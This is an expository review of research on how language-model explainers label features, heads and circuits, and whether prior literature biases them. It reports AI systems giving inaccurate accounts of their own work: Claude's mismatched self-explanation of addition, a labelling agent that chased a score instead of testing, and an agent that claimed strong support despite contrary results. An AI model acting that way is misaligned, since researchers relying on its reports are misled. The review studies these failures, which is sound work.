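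These figures are shares of runs, so they don't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence or resisted 74% of refutations. Some runs may not have contained a refutation. A language model labelled the reasoning steps, and its labels agreed well with human labels on the 25 runs checked. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since surpassed.

Agents left evidence unused more often in routine tasks, such as setting up a simulation (82%), than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). The opposite pattern would be more likely if attachment to a favourite hypothesis were the main cause, so much of the problem may be poor attention to results.

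Takahara and Mizoguchi's *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) made an agent's changes of belief easier to follow. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, had to record a probability for every hypothesis and could change it only by attaching evidence that passed a check. It could call a hypothesis supported only if the probability was 0.8 or above, and refuted if it was 0.2 or below. They ran the agent on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favors, and why.

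Evidence moved the agent's probabilities across 0.5 in both directions on all three questions. One plausible textbook mechanism, for example, started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended at or above 0.5 and was supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough.

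Some evidence supports the first interpretation. Completely new hypotheses had an average starting belief of 0.35, compared with 0.70 for refinements of earlier hypotheses and 0.81 for combinations of them. High starting beliefs therefore seem to reflect evidence from earlier in the same run more than anything the model had read. However, there were too few runs to be confident in either interpretation.

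### Models that doubt too much and move too far

The biology results in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) are quite different from what a simple account of inherited bias would predict. On that account, models would expect most hypotheses to succeed, because the literature mostly reports successes, and would then stick to that expectation.

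Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 hypotheses that real experiments have tested, in three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. A model is given a hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis. It then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Igoe and colleagues added the results one at a time so they could measure how much each one changed the model's estimate.

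The two frontier models tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time. But the probabilities themselves were poor. Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome) of 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol had 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. The main problem was underconfidence, meaning that the hypotheses were true more often than the models' probabilities implied.

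The models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a model would multiply its odds by four when the evidence justified only doubling them. Every model they tested had a slope below 1. The slopes ranged from 0.13 for a small open model to 0.89 for the same model after they trained it to give accurate probabilities, with the two frontier models in between.

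A model that favoured positive results and resisted new data would have made the opposite errors, giving probabilities that were too high and revising them too little. The errors we see are still consistent with the finding that models almost never propose null hypotheses, because a model can propose an effect nearly every time and still give it a low probability when asked.

The underconfidence may partly reflect how the test hypotheses were selected. Igoe and colleagues chose them so that half were true, but in the original data only about 9% of the drug results and 10% of the gene results were positive. A well-informed forecaster who didn't know about this selection would also have given low probabilities. The errors fit this explanation. The average gap between Claude Opus 5's probabilities and the actual frequencies was over 0.3 for drugs and genes, but only 0.08 for genetic variants,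 which came from a catalogue of mostly positive findings. However, telling models to start from 0.5 helped only a little and made them worse at ranking hypotheses.

Models that state a probability in words give slightly different answers each time, and this noise makes their changes look larger than they are. It probably doesn't explain all of the overreaction, because a trained version that gives the same answer every time had a slope of 0.41.

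A model that overreacts to single results can still learn little overall, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.39 decibans towards the truth, the least of any model. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so 1.39 decibans multiply them by about 1.4.

Other studies have found uneven updating. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found that models followed Bayesian expectations well when the evidence was true, but not with other types of evidence, and that strong evidence could make them confident but not accurate. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models came close to Bayes' rule when deciding whether to convict a defendant, but that the order of the evidence affected their decisions, which it should not do under Bayes'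 rule.

The difference between EDB-Bio and the gene-name experiment may depend on whether the model has a specific answer to remember. Zhang and Li's questions came from published conclusions, and agents could answer most of them without data. EDB-Bio asks about particular combinations of drugs, genes and cells, and Igoe and colleagues left out the most heavily studied genetic associations. No study has compared the two situations directly, but if this explanation is right, literature bias should be strongest for the best-known parts of well-known models, such as the famous heads in GPT-2 small. For a feature that nobody has written about, an explainer may be more likely to read too much into the few examples it sees. Researchers could test this by preparing intact, withdrawn and reversed data for both well-known and obscure attention heads.

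## Labels for features and activations, and the scores they receive

Nobody has written about most of the features in a large model, so an explainer that labels one usually has no published answer to recall. It could still label an unfamiliar feature as an example of a kind that is well known from the literature. The label's score may not reveal this, because the usual scores only measure how well a label predicts where the feature activates.

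### World knowledge and research knowledge

General world knowledge lets an explainer name what the passages have in common, as with the feature that activates on "RLock", "mutex" and "synchronized". It can also mislead, as it probably did when a verbaliser added a king to a passage about a dynasty, but that kind of error doesn't come from research on neural networks.

Research knowledge is what the explainer has read about how such networks work. Suppose another feature activates on words that repeat something from earlier in the text. The label "repeated words" would describe the passages. "Induction feature" would also imply that the model internally finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next, and "previous-token feature" would imply that information arrived from one position back. A list of passages and activations doesn't show where the information came from, so an explainer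 that uses either of these last two labels is probably relying on what it has read.

Language models seem to have fewer opportunities to inherit the research literature's biases when they label features than when they label attention heads. Most feature labels name a word, a topic or a grammatical pattern, while the familiar names for heads describe mechanisms.

Published ideas could still influence feature labels in several ways. The explainer could reproduce them from its training text or from examples in its prompt. Researchers could also train an explainer on older labels that contain them, or choose between labels using a score that happens to favour them.

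### An audit of 50 labels

In a project for a 2025 research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked automatic labels for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They produced the labels with Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. They judged that 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
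- Seven described the text on which the feature activates, although the feature's effect on the next word would have explained it better.
- Two were wrong. One of these described "short substrings" when the feature responded to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One took 89 words to describe a pattern that a person described in 14.

None of these error types involves a borrowed research idea, and most of the errors have simpler causes. Delphi, like the 2023 procedure, doesn't show the explainer how the feature affects the model's output. Strongly activating passages also tend to look tidier than the rest. Over 98% of a feature's activations were weaker and much noisier, so a label based on the strongest ones could easily be too broad or too narrow.

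However, the audit wasn't designed to find ideas borrowed from the research literature. A label that wrongly called something an induction feature could have counted as incorrect, too broad or unclear. The sample was also small and came from a single layer.

None of the studies of labels and scores described here measured whether labels name well-known feature types too often. Researchers could test this by counting how often explainers describe features as induction or previous-token features, then checking by experiment how often those descriptions are right.

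### Explainers trained on older labels

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to take a feature's direction as input and write a label for it. In the first stage of training, they used labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, had written most of those labels by default. If the labels shared a bias, the new explainer would learn it.

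A second stage corrects some of these errors. The explainer writes several candidate labels for a feature, and another model writes passages to match each one. He and colleagues then measure how strongly the passages activate the feature and train the explainer to prefer labels whose passages activate it more strongly. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the finished explainer's labels scored 46 out of 100 on a test of whether text written from a label activates the feature, while the default Neuronpedia labels scored 21.

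For one feature, the Neuronpedia label mentioned coding syntax and web development, but a passage about HTML written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. The trained explainer's label connected the feature to the Dart programming language, and a passage written from that label activated it strongly.

This correction would probably not remove an unsupported claim about mechanism, because a model that reads "induction feature" will write text with repeated phrases, and that text will activate any feature that responds to repetition, however the feature works. He et al. didn't test whether biases in the older labels survive training, so it is only a possibility that they do.

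Another approach leaves out the explainer altogether. As Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, point out, the usual labels depend heavily on the explainer, its prompt and the collection of text. Their method, WeightLens, works on features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a whole MLP layer. It has three main steps:

1. It uses the model's weights to find tokens with unusually strong connections to the feature.
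2. It adds tokens from the descriptions of strongly connected features in earlier layers.
3. It runs the model on each of these tokens and keeps only the ones that activate the feature.

The resulting label is essentially a list of words, so it can't contain a phrase from a research paper. WeightLens matched or outperformed existing methods on features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Induction depends on context by definition, so WeightLens avoids borrowed ideas partly because it doesn't describe the features whose descriptions are most likely to include them. For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, which does use a language model to write the description.

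### What verbalisers add to the text

A verbaliser works from activations, so it could depend less on prior knowledge than an explainer that reads passages. But it is still a language model, and activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so it could infer the text's rough content and answer from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this using questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared two methods of verbalising activations, LIT and Patchscopes, with a simple baseline in which the same language model answered from the original text alone. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without that training.

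| Average accuracy over six kinds of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text. A high score on these questions therefore isn't evidence that the verbalisers learned anything from the activations that wasn't in the text, though they may have.

Li and colleagues trained subject models on facts about invented people, so a verbaliser could get them right only by reading them from the activations or guessing. In one version, each person's attributes matched common associations with their name, and a LIT verbaliser got the country of origin right 72% of the time. In another version, they shuffled the attributes before training the subject model, and accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalisers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled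 ones the subject model had learned, so the verbalisers seem to have been guessing from the names. When the names and attributes were both completely made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

The reverse experiment is closer to the problem of inherited bias. Only the verbaliser, not the subject model, had learned the made-up facts. An accurate verbaliser should have reported none of them, but LIT gave the made-up answers 12–45% of the time and Patchscopes 24–50%. Some of these matches were probably lucky, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the verbaliser could only have learned those values in its own training, so it was presenting its own knowledge as the subject model's.

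A verbaliser could do the same with a published claim about how language models work, but Li and colleagues tested facts about people, not interpretability research. They also used fairly small models and older methods. Newer verbalisers can sometimes recover information that isn't in the text, as activation oracles did in the Taboo test.

### A test against the transcript alone

More recently, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict what a model will do, in *Would this change your answer?*. They began with unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B read code that called a function with the arguments 10 and 2. It usually claimed that the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When an AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error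 fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into questions about whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the answers. In some runs it saw only the transcript, and in others it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

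None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

Claude Opus 4.8 did make some use of the tools. In the coding example, the natural language autoencoder's description included a random integer "between min and max", which correctly pointed to the parameter names. But in other cases the tools missed the cause or suggested a wrong one, which cancelled out the gains. Their outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predicting model had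 to infer the link itself, and prior expectations could easily influence that step.

This result is about predicting behaviour, so it doesn't show that the tools' descriptions were false. The test also favoured the transcript, because every correct answer depended on an edit to the prompt. In the accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers point out that people often use these tools for questions that are harder to test, such as whether a model suspected that it was being evaluated. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something, but those cases were artificial. For ordinary behaviour, the researchers now treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

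For a similar reason, a description's fluency is weak evidence that it is accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a comparison with choice-blindness experiments, in which psychologists record a person's decision, give misleading feedback about it, and ask for an explanation. People can give coherent and confident explanations that don't match the recorded decision. The psychologists can detect the mismatch only because they have a separate record of the decision, and users of a verbaliser usually have no equivalent record.

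### How Claude explained its own addition

Researchers can also ask a model to explain itself, but its explanation may be wrong. In a well-known example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It finds two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum at roughly 92 and another that works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95.

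When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, the explanation came from ordinary text. Schoolbooks correctly describe how people carry, and Claude could misapply that description to itself without any mistake in the interpretability literature.

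The example shows that a familiar explanation can replace the true one, but it does not show that the familiar one came from the research literature. It is also only one case, and Anthropic's tracing method captures only part of the computation, even for short prompts.

A correct self-report can also come from training text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to, not because it examined its own architecture. Similarly, later models were probably trained on descriptions of the parallel paths Claude uses to add numbers, so a model that describes its own addition this way could be repeating Anthropic's research. The description might also be wrong for that model.

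Other evidence suggests that self-reports can be informative. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models made choices and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute of the options. Their reports correlated with the weights that explained their choices (0.54 and 0.50). After the models were trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that weren't in the training. But these reports concerned stable preferences, which show up in behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can report the steps of a particular computation.

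### What the standard scores measure

Two common scores judge a label by how well another language model can use it to predict activations.

For a *simulation score*, a model reads the label and predicts the feature's activation on every token in a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real activations a, over all the tokens together:

r = covariance(a, p) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of p)

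A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

For a *fuzzing score*, a model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the real examples, the feature is active on the marked tokens. In the false examples, it isn't active anywhere in the passage. Researchers often report balanced accuracy:

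balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of real examples accepted + share of false examples rejected)

Guessing gives 0.5. A related score, detection, uses whole passages without marks.

All three scores test claims about where a feature activates. For a feature that responds to repetition, the labels "repeated words" and "induction feature" would lead to nearly the same predictions and so nearly the same score. If the explainer borrowed "induction feature" from the literature and the feature worked some other way, the score would not reveal the error. Even a label with the wrong scope can score well if the test passages leave out the cases where it fails, as random passages usually will.

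Parkhamchuk and Payne found that scores can also penalise careful labels. They asked interpretability researchers to label features using Neuronpedia's tools, including tests with new prompts and experiments that changed a feature's activation. They also built an agent that could run similar tests.

| Average score on 27 features | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% |
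| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

In one case, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels more accurate, but harder for the scoring model to apply because of the qualifications they contain. Their judgement partly reflects their own criteria, which the human labels were written to meet. A simpler label can also be better for some purposes. But a drop of nearly 40 points is large for a label that mainly added related phrases.

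The scores also influenced what the agent wrote. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. It rarely used its tool for testing a feature's effect on output, since the results didn't raise its score. It rewrote one feature's label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating further. Explainers that aim for the same score could therefore produce similar labels, even if the literature has no influence.

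### Random networks and random directions

If a score measured whether a label describes something the model has learned, labels for an untrained network should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and then did the fuzzing test.

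The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more in smaller models. Heap and colleagues also tested a control that replaced each token's initial representation with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The control's scores were close to chance.

The control helps explain why random networks do so well. A random network still represents the same word in a similar way each time, so a feature can respond to that word and an explainer can label the feature correctly. Features in the random networks tended to activate on one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks became less specific to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model was building more abstract concepts.

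Many labels for random networks may therefore be true, even though they describe nothing that the network learned. A high average score doesn't show whether a trained model's features are more interesting than a random network's. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and their measure of how many tokens a feature responds to did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

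Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature activates, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. In one version, they started the directions at random and kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. Labels for these features scored 0.87 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

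This comparison is only weak evidence that random directions are almost as easy to explain as learned ones. The directions still had considerable room to learn, since one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have turned by about 37 degrees. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature activates, which is what labels of this kind describe. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed a random encoder instead, labels did much worse, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. The experiment still shows that a high label score doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

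### Rules that never read the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a simple rule could get a good score without seeing the label. The latest version, from December 2026, examines 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small.

The software used for these runs marks real and false examples differently. In a real example, it marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that example. In a false example, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which it calculates from all the active tokens in the real examples, including weakly active ones. False examples therefore had more marks on average (3.6) than real ones (1.9).

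Chen's rule accepts an example unless it has the fixed number of marks used in false examples. It is wrong only when a real example also has that number. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

The rule has an advantage because Chen gives it the number of marks in the false examples. Chen also tried a rule that lacks this information and accepts any example with fewer marks than the highest count in its run.

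| Fuzzing runs | Rule told the count | Rule not told the count | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, original 500 features | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 other features | – | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | 0.981 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Chen found the second rule after looking at the data, then kept it unchanged and preregistered the test on 500 other features. The rule still beat the language models in that test. For Gemma, there were only 27 runs, too few to show whether the second rule was really better. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and the stored activations.

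Simulation scores can have a similar weakness. Neuronpedia usually cuts its stored passages so that the strongest activation is in the middle. A rule that predicts activation only on the middle token had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored below this rule on a smaller set of 49 features, with an average correlation of 0.48, even though it was given the labels.

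The language models don't seem to have used the mark-counting shortcut. When Chen gave real and false examples the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's barely changed. When Chen used passages cut at random positions, Jev's correlation was 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with labels from other features. A score can therefore contain information about a label, but its level is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score on the same examples.

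Chen didn't show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the randomly cut ones (a correlation of 0.73), and a preregistered test found no clear distortion. That test may not be very sensitive, though. When Chen added a position cue for half of a set of 43 features, the test missed the problem in all 200 trials. Chen could recheck one published comparison between two autoencoders, whose fuzzing scores had differed by 0.03. Removing the shortcut changed that difference by only 0.004.

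The scores could rank two autoencoders correctly even if the explainer's labels carry an inherited bias. If the explainer applies the same borrowed idea to features from both autoencoders, the resulting labels could raise or lower both scores by a similar amount and leave the order unchanged.

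## Agents that explain circuits, and a circuit they had memorised

An explainer is most likely to recall a published answer when it studies a famous circuit. While building an interpretability agent, Haklay and colleagues found that its language model could recite one of the circuits they had asked it to explain. They then tested how much its explanations depended on the experimental data. Their test is the most direct evidence so far about recall in interpretability, but it covered only one circuit and one explainer model.

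### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together, the heads find the name that appears twice and output the other one. Writing "9.6" for head 6 in layer 9, the published roles are:

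- *Previous-token heads* (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the first "John" to the position after it.
- *Duplicate-token heads* (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and signal that the name is a repeat.
- *Induction heads* (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) detect the same repetition using the information that the previous-token heads copied.
- *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name. The S stands for "subject".
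- *Name mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- *Negative name movers* (10.7 and 11.10) lower the probability of the name they attend to, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident.
- *Backup name movers*, the remaining eight heads, take over when the main name movers are disabled.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit on its own behaves like the full model, whether it leaves out any heads that matter, and whether it includes any that don't. The results supported their explanation but pointed to gaps in it.

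Later work supports at least one link in the circuit, Wang and colleagues' claim that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. Where a head attends depends on how a query from the current position compares with keys from earlier positions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) tested the claim on 100 prompts with a different method. The S-inhibition heads typically ranked first among earlier heads for influence on the name movers' queries, but only tenth for influence on the keys. An explainer that recited this part of the circuit would probably be right.

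### What the agent did

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent the components of circuits that other researchers had already found, and asked it what each component did. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, without web access, and had three main tools:

- *Attention maps* show which tokens a head attends to from a given position.
- The *logit lens* converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token, which gives a rough idea of what the component promotes.
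- *Patching* replaces a component's activation with one from a different prompt and measures how the model's predictions change.

For each component, the agent started with example prompts and some initial results. In each round it wrote two to five hypotheses, ran experiments to choose between them, and revised them. Its instructions required it to use patching and to test its hypotheses on new prompts as well as the ones supplied.

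In the initial results, head 9.9, a name mover, put 81–87% of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent proposed five hypotheses, including that the head attends to whoever isn't acting, whatever the verb, and that it simply attends more to names near the start. It then planned tests with other verbs, the names in the opposite order, and a third person added.

The agent concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action, which is close to the published role. But it also concluded that the head carries information about position or structure, not the identity of a name. That is hard to reconcile with the published account, in which the head copies the name itself, so Claude did not simply repeat whatever it knew about this head. The conclusion also fits poorly with the agent's own logit-lens results, where the head's output promoted that name with a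 probability near 1. The distinction may have come from the agent's instructions, which repeatedly told it to test whether a component carries positional or semantic information.

After the agent had explained every component, a separate step grouped the components by similar function. GPT-5 judged whether each explanation matched the component's published role, and a second score measured how closely the groups matched the published ones. Haklay and colleagues also tested a one-shot explainer based on the same Claude model.

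They used six published circuit analyses:

| Task | Subject model | What the model completes | Published components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | "… John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | 18 in 6 groups |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | The same kind of sentence | 14 in 7 groups |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | 12 in 2 groups |
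| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "CE", after "The Chief Executive Officer", with "O" | 8 in 3 groups |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | The colour of one of several objects described earlier | 27 in 3 groups |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | "Box F contains the" with the right object | 64 entries in 4 groups |

The list for GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit leaves out the backup name movers. The published entity-tracking list puts one head in three groups, so it doesn't give every head a single role.

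The agent appeared competitive when measured against the experts' explanations, although its results varied a lot between runs. But the scores were based only on the final explanation, so an agent that remembered a head's role would get the same credit as one that worked it out from experiments.

### Signs of recall

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude had memorised the indirect-object circuit by giving it the circuit's name and an example sentence, but no experimental results, and asking for everything it knew. Claude named the original paper and listed heads by layer and number. The excerpt that Haklay and colleagues print covers five of the circuit's seven groups and includes all 16 heads in those groups. Its only mistakes are listing 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads.

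GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit, but less accurately. It named ten heads and got the roles of seven right. One of these was 10.10, which *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also lists as a backup name mover. GPT-5 wrongly called 7.6 an S-inhibition head, described two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads, and credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

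A judge's knowledge of the published answer can distort its scores even when the explainer lacks that knowledge. The judge might mark a vague explanation correct by reading the familiar role into it, or give an explanation credit for using a famous term despite little supporting evidence. These effects are possible but have not been measured, and the judge's task was already to compare each explanation with the published one.

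The one-shot explainer also showed a trace of recall when it described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern, the original paper's own term. Most explanations used other wording, however, and Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task. Reading the explanations would therefore have been a poor way to find out that Claude knew the circuit, which Haklay and colleagues discovered only by asking.

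The entity-tracking task showed a less obvious problem. Claude repeatedly said that it didn't recognise this circuit, but before it saw any data, it guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one. It suggested that early heads link each object to its box, later heads find the box in the question, and the last heads retrieve the object. Claude could have reached this guess by sensible reasoning about what any solution needs, without any memory of the paper.

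Claude's guess also showed signs of what it had read. Claude cited indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 as similar and said that such circuits typically have early heads in layers 0–3, middle heads in layers 4–7 and late heads in layers 8–11. Those numbers fit GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The published entity-tracking circuit is in LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, and the heads that retrieve the object are in layers 14–29. This wasn't exactly a mistake, because the prompt didn't name the subject model and Claude made clear that it was describing similar circuits. Although it is only one answer, it is a small example of what a literature prior might look like, with the field's most familiar model as the default.

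### Shuffling the evidence

Knowing a circuit doesn't mean relying on that knowledge. To test whether Claude did, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the results of its experiments with noise. For each result, they made a version with the numbers randomly shuffled, then mixed the two:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude saw the real results when α was 0 and only shuffled results when α was 1. Haklay and colleagues also tested α at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They used only the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and ran both the agent and the one-shot explainer three times at each level.

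Both systems' accuracy changed little up to a noise level of 0.7 and then fell substantially. If Claude had been reciting the circuit from memory, even the highest noise levels should have made little difference. Fully shuffled results are worse than no results, because they point strongly to the wrong tokens. Under these conditions, Claude's explanations moved away from the published roles, although it could have recited them correctly.

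The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 87% of its attention to the right name. When α is 0.7, that name keeps about 26%, while a random token gets about 61%. An explainer that chose the token with the most attention would already be wrong. Claude may have used its memory of the circuit to decide which of the two tokens the head really attended to.

But Claude could also have found the real pattern without knowing the circuit. If each result is shuffled differently, the false peaks land on different tokens from one prompt to the next, while the real signal is always on the other person's name, so an explainer could notice the difference by comparing several prompts. General knowledge would help too, since a name is a much more plausible answer than a comma. Haklay and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Running the same test on a circuit that Claude can't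 recite would help distinguish them, because memory could not keep that curve flat.

The noise test also can't show what Claude would do if clean data consistently supported a role different from the published one, because shuffled data don't support any particular rival explanation. Zhang and Li used reversed data, which do support a specific alternative, to measure evidence-grounded accuracy in biology.

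Even with the real results, neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly, although Claude had nearly all of those roles in memory. This is further evidence against simple recitation, and Haklay and colleagues found it the most surprising of their observations about memorisation. Claude may have worked from the data and sometimes misread them. It may also have often failed to connect the task with the circuit it knew, since the recall question had named the circuit and the task had not.

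### Where the agent disagreed with published labels

In the best-known disagreement, the researchers who studied the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M called head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't show that pattern consistently. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text, it gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of them.

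*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to heads using inputs from the task under study, rather than taking the roles from earlier papers, because a head's role depends on the text it processes. Head 2.6, for example, may copy from the previous token in sentences about Mary and John and do something else in most other text. The labels still depend on the thresholds researchers choose, and halving or doubling the thresholds for three roles changed 7–35% of the labels.

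A larger set of disagreements came from entity tracking, where 40 "value fetcher" heads are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it to the output. After the systems' explanations differed from the published one for several of these heads, Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. They found that 28 of the heads attended most to the right object in fewer than half of the examples. Head 24.5 did so in only 17% of them, and in 66% the token it promoted most was one of the wrong objects.

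The label "value fetcher" has some basis. With seven boxes, as in Haklay and colleagues' example, a head that picked objects at random would be right about 14% of the time. Most of the 40 heads did much better, and the best reached 90%. The label may describe what the heads do together fairly well but describe some individual heads poorly. An agent that explains heads one at a time is likely to detect the difference.

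In both circuits, an explainer's disagreement with the literature led researchers to re-examine a label that was too broad. Under the scoring method, such a disagreement would normally count as the explainer's error. If developers choose or train agents using scores like these, they could favour agents that repeat published labels, including inaccurate ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

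These cases don't show that Claude resists inherited bias. To test that, researchers need a circuit whose published account is both wrong and known to the explainer. Claude knew the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, but the published account of it seems to be largely right. The labels in Pythia-160M and the entity-tracking circuit are more doubtful, but there is no sign that Claude had memorised them. Claude did know that indirect-object circuits contain previous-token heads. That may have given it some reason to expect one in Pythia, but this is weaker than remembering the label for a particular head.

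The study shows that an explainer can have memorised a circuit in detail without revealing it, and that its explanations can still depend on the data. The study did not test whether the explainer would repeat a famous mistake.

### An agent that kept the published conclusion

Bai and colleagues report the closest thing to a counterexample. They gave a research agent the goal and hypothesis of the original indirect-object study and asked it to test the hypothesis. The agent measured how much of the full model's preference for the right name its circuit retained. A circuit that explained the behaviour well would score near 100%, but this one scored −4.2%, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

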